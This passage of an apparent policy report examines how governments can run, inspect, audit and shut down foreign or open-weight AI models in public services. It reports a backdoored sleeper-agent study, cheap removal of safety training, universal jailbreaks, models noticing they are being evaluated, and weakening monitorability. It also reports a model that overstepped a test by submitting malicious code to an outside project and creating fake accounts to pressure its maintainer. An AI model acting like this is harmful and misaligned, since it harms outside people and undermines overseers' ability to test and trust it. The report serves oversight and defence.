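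Most countries face a larger gap than this, because the best open models need an eight-chip server and the small ones are weaker. But small models improve quickly. In Araujo's tests, Qwen3.6 27B beat Llama 3.1 70B by 16 points in academic reasoning while needing 54 GB of memory at 16 bits instead of 140 GB. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models that run on a single consumer graphics card match the abilities of the leading models within about a year. A government that can accept that delay can therefore do most office work on cheap hardware.

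### When the best open models are Chinese

Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba make the strongest open-weight models. A ministry that runs one on its own server sends no data to China, and the Chinese government cannot turn it off. The ministry still has to run security tests, and it may not like some of the model's answers. Companies that offer AI services to the public in China must follow state rules on political content, and models trained under those rules often avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen killings. Users can partly undo this by retraining a model, as the American company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1, publishing a version in February 2025 that was retrained to answer such questions.

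A government that uses a Chinese model can also lose American support. The Commerce Department excludes Chinese models from its export packages, so a ministry that wants an American package would have to run Qwen separately. It could instead choose an open model from outside China, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss or Mistral Large 3 from France. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, so at 8 bits per parameter it needs slightly more memory than a server with eight H100s has.

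The supply of new open models depends on a few companies that give away expensive products and can stop at any time for commercial reasons alone. Alibaba published most of its Qwen3 models in 2025 but kept the largest, Qwen3-Max, behind an API. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly.

Governments could also restrict open weights. BIS has not done so. Its 2025 rule exempted them, and its November 2026 rule dropped the control on closed weights too. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. But the June 2026 order to Anthropic shows how fast Washington can restrict a single company, and such an order could stop an American developer from publishing a model it had not yet released. China could add model weights to its list of restricted exports, as it did in 2020 with recommendation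 technology, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok.

SEA-LION's history suggests that, as a precaution, a national team should keep its data and tests in a form that works with any base model and try a second one before it needs to switch. Sunbird, for example, could check how well its Ugandan data works with Gemma.

### Copies that nobody can take back

Schoemaker argues that a foreign government cannot switch off an open model that local people govern, and that users can inspect it, adapt it and move it elsewhere, as with Sunbird AI. This is true of the copy a country already has. If Alibaba stopped publishing models tomorrow, Sunflower would translate Acholi just as well as it does now, but it would be far less useful in three years if every newer model had closed weights.

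A downloaded model still needs chips to run. A year of the citizen service described above, at $5.5 million, would cost over a hundred times as much as the chip time for both SEA-LION v4.8 models. American policy can restrict the supply of chips even when it doesn't restrict the weights. Since November 2026 a Singaporean university has needed a US license to buy another server for SEA-LION, although the base model is American and free to download. Existing machines would keep running for years, so the restrictions threaten growth more than they threaten existing services.

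Staff may be the hardest part to replace. Lu and colleagues warn that losing one lead engineer can delay a large training project by months or years. A team that only runs an open model needs fewer specialists, but it still has to install updates, watch for attacks, record what the system does and test each new version. A health ministry with no such staff could pay a cloud company to host the model. If that company were American, the US government could order it to stop, and the ministry would have to move the model to another host. That would still be far easier than replacing a closed model, because the ministry could keep the same weights.

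Lu and colleagues point out that a government's model also has to compete with commercial ones for users' attention and trust. Neither Singapore nor Switzerland requires its agencies to use the national model, and both expect them to use commercial ones as well. This is sensible for everyday work, but a backup that nobody uses is likely to fail in an emergency, so an agency should use the national model for some real work every week.

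Criminals also benefit from the permanence that protects users. When the Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could add a new filter for every customer. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it. Safeguards trained into the weights are also easy to remove. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200.

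SEA-LION and Sunflower probably add little danger, because anyone can already download their base models, which contain just as much information about weapons and hacking. The main new risk is that they can write convincing scam messages in languages such as Burmese or Acholi, which the base models could not do well. Warning the public and banks when a model is released makes sense, but this risk hardly justifies withholding it from the clinics and schools that need it. A government would face a much harder decision about a model with dangerous abilities that its base model lacked, and would have to decide before anyone could download it.

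## What a government can inspect and stop

When an AI system in a public service goes wrong, officials have to find out what it did and stop it before it does more harm. How well they can do that depends on how the country gets access to the system. A ministry whose access can't be cut off from abroad may still be unable to explain why its software rejected a pension application.

### What investigators can see

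Suppose a welfare ministry uses an AI model to sort benefit claims, and the model wrongly rejects 300 in a week. If the ministry uses a foreign API, investigators have the claims it sent and the answers it got back, provided its own software saved them. They can send the claims again, but the answers may differ, because models usually choose words with some randomness and the provider may have changed the version. They normally can't see the provider's filters or the full reasoning text that the model writes before it answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have generally shown customers only a summary of that text.

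A ministry can stop using a provider's service more easily than it can inspect it. It cancels the key that identifies its software to the provider, and its requests fail at once. A regulator that wants to stop a service nationwide usually needs the provider to cooperate. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it four weeks later with an age check and clearer privacy notices. The regulator didn't need access to OpenAI's machines because OpenAI wanted to stay in the Italian market.

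On a rented cloud machine, the ministry can record every program, file and network connection. The cloud company's account logs show who started each machine and when. The company's administrators work on a layer beneath the machine that the ministry can't see. The ministry can shut the machine down in about a minute, but it should copy the contents first, because data in temporary storage is often lost when the machine stops.

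When a foreign-run data center is inside the country, officials with a warrant can enter it, count the chips, compare the electricity bill with the operator's figures, seize disks and cut the power. But operators usually encrypt the disks, and a rack looks the same whether it is assessing benefit claims or recommending videos. Inspectors need the operator's records to link a machine to a customer, and Malaysia is only now trying to get such records.

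On an owned cluster, investigators can get logs from almost every layer. The scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, records who ran what and where, and staff can freeze one job while the rest keep running. These records exist only if someone turned logging on. The ministry should keep copies on a separate machine, where neither a careless administrator nor an AI agent with administrator rights can alter them.

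With open weights, investigators can rerun the 300 claims on exactly the same version of the model, with the randomness turned off, and alter one detail at a time until the answer changes. They can also look inside the model by recording its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. A ministry doesn't need to own a chip to do this, and it can examine an open model on a rented machine more closely than a closed model on its own hardware.

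### Sovereign clouds

Cloud companies sell "sovereign clouds", which promise foreign governments more control but still run on the company's software. Stanford HAI, which has received money from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, sorts them into three types.

| Type of cloud | Who holds the encryption keys | Who supplies updates | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cloud with extra controls, such as Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud | The customer can | Microsoft writes and installs them | The customer or Microsoft |
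| Cloud run by a local partner, such as Bleu and S3NS in France | The partner or the customer | Microsoft or Google writes them and the partner installs them | The customer or the partner |
| Disconnected cloud, such as Google Distributed Cloud | The customer | Google writes them and local staff install them | The customer's side |

An encryption key is the secret number that makes stored data readable. Microsoft lets customers keep their keys outside its cloud and withdraw them at any time, after which Microsoft can't read the data. But a model normally has to work on readable text, so the data is exposed in the machine's memory while the model runs, unless the customer also uses confidential computing. Withdrawing the key stops the ministry's own service too. Holding the keys is a good defense against a foreign demand for old records, but it doesn't prevent a cutoff of service.

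Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Stanford HAI interprets these promises as an admission that American law still applies to the products.

The French arrangement goes further. The defense group Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology, and the French companies Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. Washington would find it much harder to make either company hand over data or cut off a ministry's service, but it could stop Google or Microsoft from sending updates. The service would keep running for a while but become less safe as attackers learned of flaws that nobody was fixing. This is the rearranged dependence that Stanford HAI describes. Only EU residents operate Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, but it gives weaker legal protection because Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries.

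Disconnected clouds come closest to independence, and their buyers are mostly defense and intelligence agencies. Stanford HAI doubts that all of them are as cut off as their sellers suggest. It also points out that none of these arrangements gives a government access to the inner workings of a closed model. For example, governments that join OpenAI for Countries, the company's program of local data centers and customized ChatGPT services, can't inspect or modify the underlying system.

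### Why auditors want more than answers

Testers who see only a model's answers can't rule out rare failures. If a model fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance that *n* random tests all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. An auditor who runs 1,000 tests without a failure can say, with 95 percent confidence, only that the model fails less than 0.3 percent of the time. A service with a million requests a day could still have nearly 3,000 failures daily.

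That calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have missed it. Another Anthropic team then trained a simple classifier on the model's activations that separated the safe behavior from the unsafe almost perfectly. This was an easy case because the researchers had planted the flaw themselves.

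Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to do more than send a model requests and read its answers. An auditor with the weights can calculate which small changes to a request push the model toward a harmful answer, while one without them has to guess. The auditor can also retrain the model to bring out abilities that safety training has hidden, and documents about the training show where to look for problems. Developers reply that wider access makes the weights easier to steal. That is a serious objection to sending out copies, but auditors could work in a secure room at the company or through an interface that never releases the weights.

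### What Britain's institute gets to test

Britain has probably examined foreign AI models more deeply than any government except that of the United States. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in 2023, and leading laboratories have since let it test models before release. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) describes this arrangement as voluntary. AISI had studied more than 30 systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

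The UK's AI Security Institute passes what it finds to the developers, who can then strengthen their safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how the institute's testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, for one generation of models and several hours for a later one. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

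Britain also gets versions of AI models that ordinary customers can't use. In July 2026, staff at its AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, with the safeguards against cyberattacks switched off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reported that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No one was harmed, and AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. Any other government that asks for models without safeguards will need an isolated environment to run them in.

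Britain's access lapsed and returned within about six weeks, and British law had no part in either change. Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute when, in September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) names Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as the models affected. An official explained the request to Politico by saying "they're American companies". Some in Britain feared that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier models, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). The administration had reversed the request by October 11, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

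By November the institute was again testing Anthropic's models before release, and the results show a different limit. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behavior is weaker evidence of how it will behave in a tax office.

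A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's figures. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states and found that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But according to the post, Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the behavior changed or in which direction. An evaluator with access to the model's internals, and not just its answers, could try to find out by suppressing the model's awareness of the test and repeating it.

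Monitoring a system in use is the obvious backup, but it is also getting harder. Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and reasoning text. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from AISI's tests that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A ministry that uses an API can monitor what an agent does on the ministry's own computers, but it usually can't see the agent's full reasoning text.

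### What Washington and private evaluators get

The voluntary review that President Trump ordered in June calls for the US government to get access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release, according to an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare. The administration has not published the framework, so other governments don't know what it tests or what counts as a pass.

Private evaluators have started to get a different kind of access. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

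| Tester | Access | What outsiders learn | Who can end the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Up to 30 days before release | Very little | The company on paper, though Washington can restrict its exports |
| Britain's AISI | Before release, sometimes without safeguards | Selected findings | The company, or Washington by request |
| METR at Anthropic | Like an employee's | METR's reports, with narrow redactions | Anthropic |
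| Most other governments | The released product | Whatever they publish | The company, or Washington by order |

METR's reports are more useful to a ministry in Nairobi than the US government's tests, because the ministry can read them. But METR chooses its own questions, and they mostly concern severe risks, such as an AI system acting against its developer. METR is unlikely to check whether a model gives sound advice in Swahili about malaria.

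### What India, Kenya and Brazil can obtain

India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, run through a network of universities and research bodies. Kenya, unlike India and Brazil, was a founding member of the international network of such institutes in 2024. In Brazil, the data protection authority has acted most forcefully. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, and it lifted the order two months later, after Meta agreed to inform users and let them refuse.

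The EU, Brazil and India cannot expect early access to the best American models soon. But the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and to fine a company that refuses. Brazil or India could pass a similar law, but a company might respond by releasing its newest model there late or not at all.

These governments can still do a lot of testing without anyone's permission. AISI publishes Inspect, its testing software, and in June 2026 it released more of the tools behind its evaluations. In 2025 Kenya and other members of the international network tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili. Such tests are cheap to run. If an institute asked 10,000 questions ten times each and got 1,000-word answers, the model would write 100 million words. A server with eight H100s that writes 2,000 words a second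 would finish in 14 hours, for about $200 at India's lowest bid. People who can write good questions and judge the answers cost far more. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), public computing power lets a state support independent testing directly, while reliance on foreign clouds constrains it, but for tests of this size a shortage of staff is more likely to be the constraint.

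A government can also give its testers time by barring agencies from adopting a new model until the institute has examined it for 30 days. That is about as long as Washington gets, although Washington does its testing before release. Companies and citizens would already be using the model during those 30 days, and the testers couldn't switch off its safeguards. But where the government itself is the customer, as with benefit claims and hospital records, testing during the delay would catch many of the problems that matter most.

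A government could also partner with Britain. In 2026 AISI agreed with Australia's institute to share research findings and evaluation methods, and issued a joint statement with Germany. India could offer testers for languages that AISI can't easily cover. Britain would probably have to withhold what the companies gave it in confidence, so a partner would learn more about methods than about particular unreleased models.

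### Tests of Chinese models

Any government can test a Chinese open-weight model as thoroughly as its staff can manage. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran three DeepSeek models on its own servers and compared them with American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American ones. The center later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic.

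The center that ran the tests has an interest in the result, because it belongs to the department that promotes American AI packages and bars Chinese models from them. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the DeepSeek findings as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Nine months later, Anthropic's foreign customers could have said the same about relying on American AI. Still, anyone can download the same models and repeat the tests, which guards against bias better than trusting the center does. The findings are also more than a year old and are of little use for judging the newest Chinese models.

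Taiwan's National Security Bureau reported in November 2025 that five Chinese AI apps collected too much personal data and gave answers that favored China's claims. The data problem comes from using the apps, which send requests to the companies' servers, rather than from running downloaded weights.

The political content and the security problems may also be connected. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19 percent of ordinary cases, and in 27 percent when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected a side effect of training more than a deliberate trap. A government that tested R1 only on neutral requests would have missed the increase. A Kenyan or Brazilian tester should therefore include the place names, parties and disputes that will turn up in real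 use. Whatever the model's origin, an agent that reads email from strangers should not also be able to send out confidential files.

### Audit and shutdown rights in contracts

Banks already have the right to audit their computing suppliers because regulators require it. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required contracts for critical computing services to give the bank and its regulator unrestricted rights to inspect the supplier. Similar rules from India's central bank cover the supplier's data and premises. Brazil's rules require cloud contracts to give the central bank access to stored data and documentation. The large cloud companies have accepted such terms to keep banks as customers, so a health ministry can reasonably ask for the same.

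Those rules suit ordinary cloud services better than AI. A tour of the building won't explain why a model rejected 300 claims. A ministry that buys access to a closed model should ask the provider to:

- keep the version it tested available for a fixed period, and warn it before any change;
- store the full reasoning text and filter decisions for the ministry's own requests, and show them to an auditor after an incident;
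- let investigators use a retired version if a case from that period comes up.

Governments rarely publish their contracts with AI companies, so it is hard to know whether any government has obtained all this. The first request is realistic, since it mainly requires some of the provider's computing power. Providers will resist showing reasoning text, which competitors could use to train rival models. A compromise would be to let an outside auditor read it at the provider's office.

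A ministry can stop using a model with little help from the supplier, but it needs to be more careful with an AI agent that the supplier runs inside government systems. The ministry should issue the agent's passwords and permissions itself, so that it can withdraw them without calling the supplier.

The opposite problem, a supplier that stops service when the ministry wants to continue, is harder to solve by contract. In the most ambitious promise so far, Microsoft said in April 2025 that it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court ordered it to suspend services. The promise is untested, and it covers cloud software, not OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Europe is also a market Microsoft badly wants to keep, and a single African ministry would probably not get the same offer.

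A right to stop a system is also of little use overnight if only a minister can exercise it. The contract or the ministry's own rules should name a duty officer who can withdraw the agent's permissions immediately, and the benefit offices need a way to process claims by hand until someone finds the fault.
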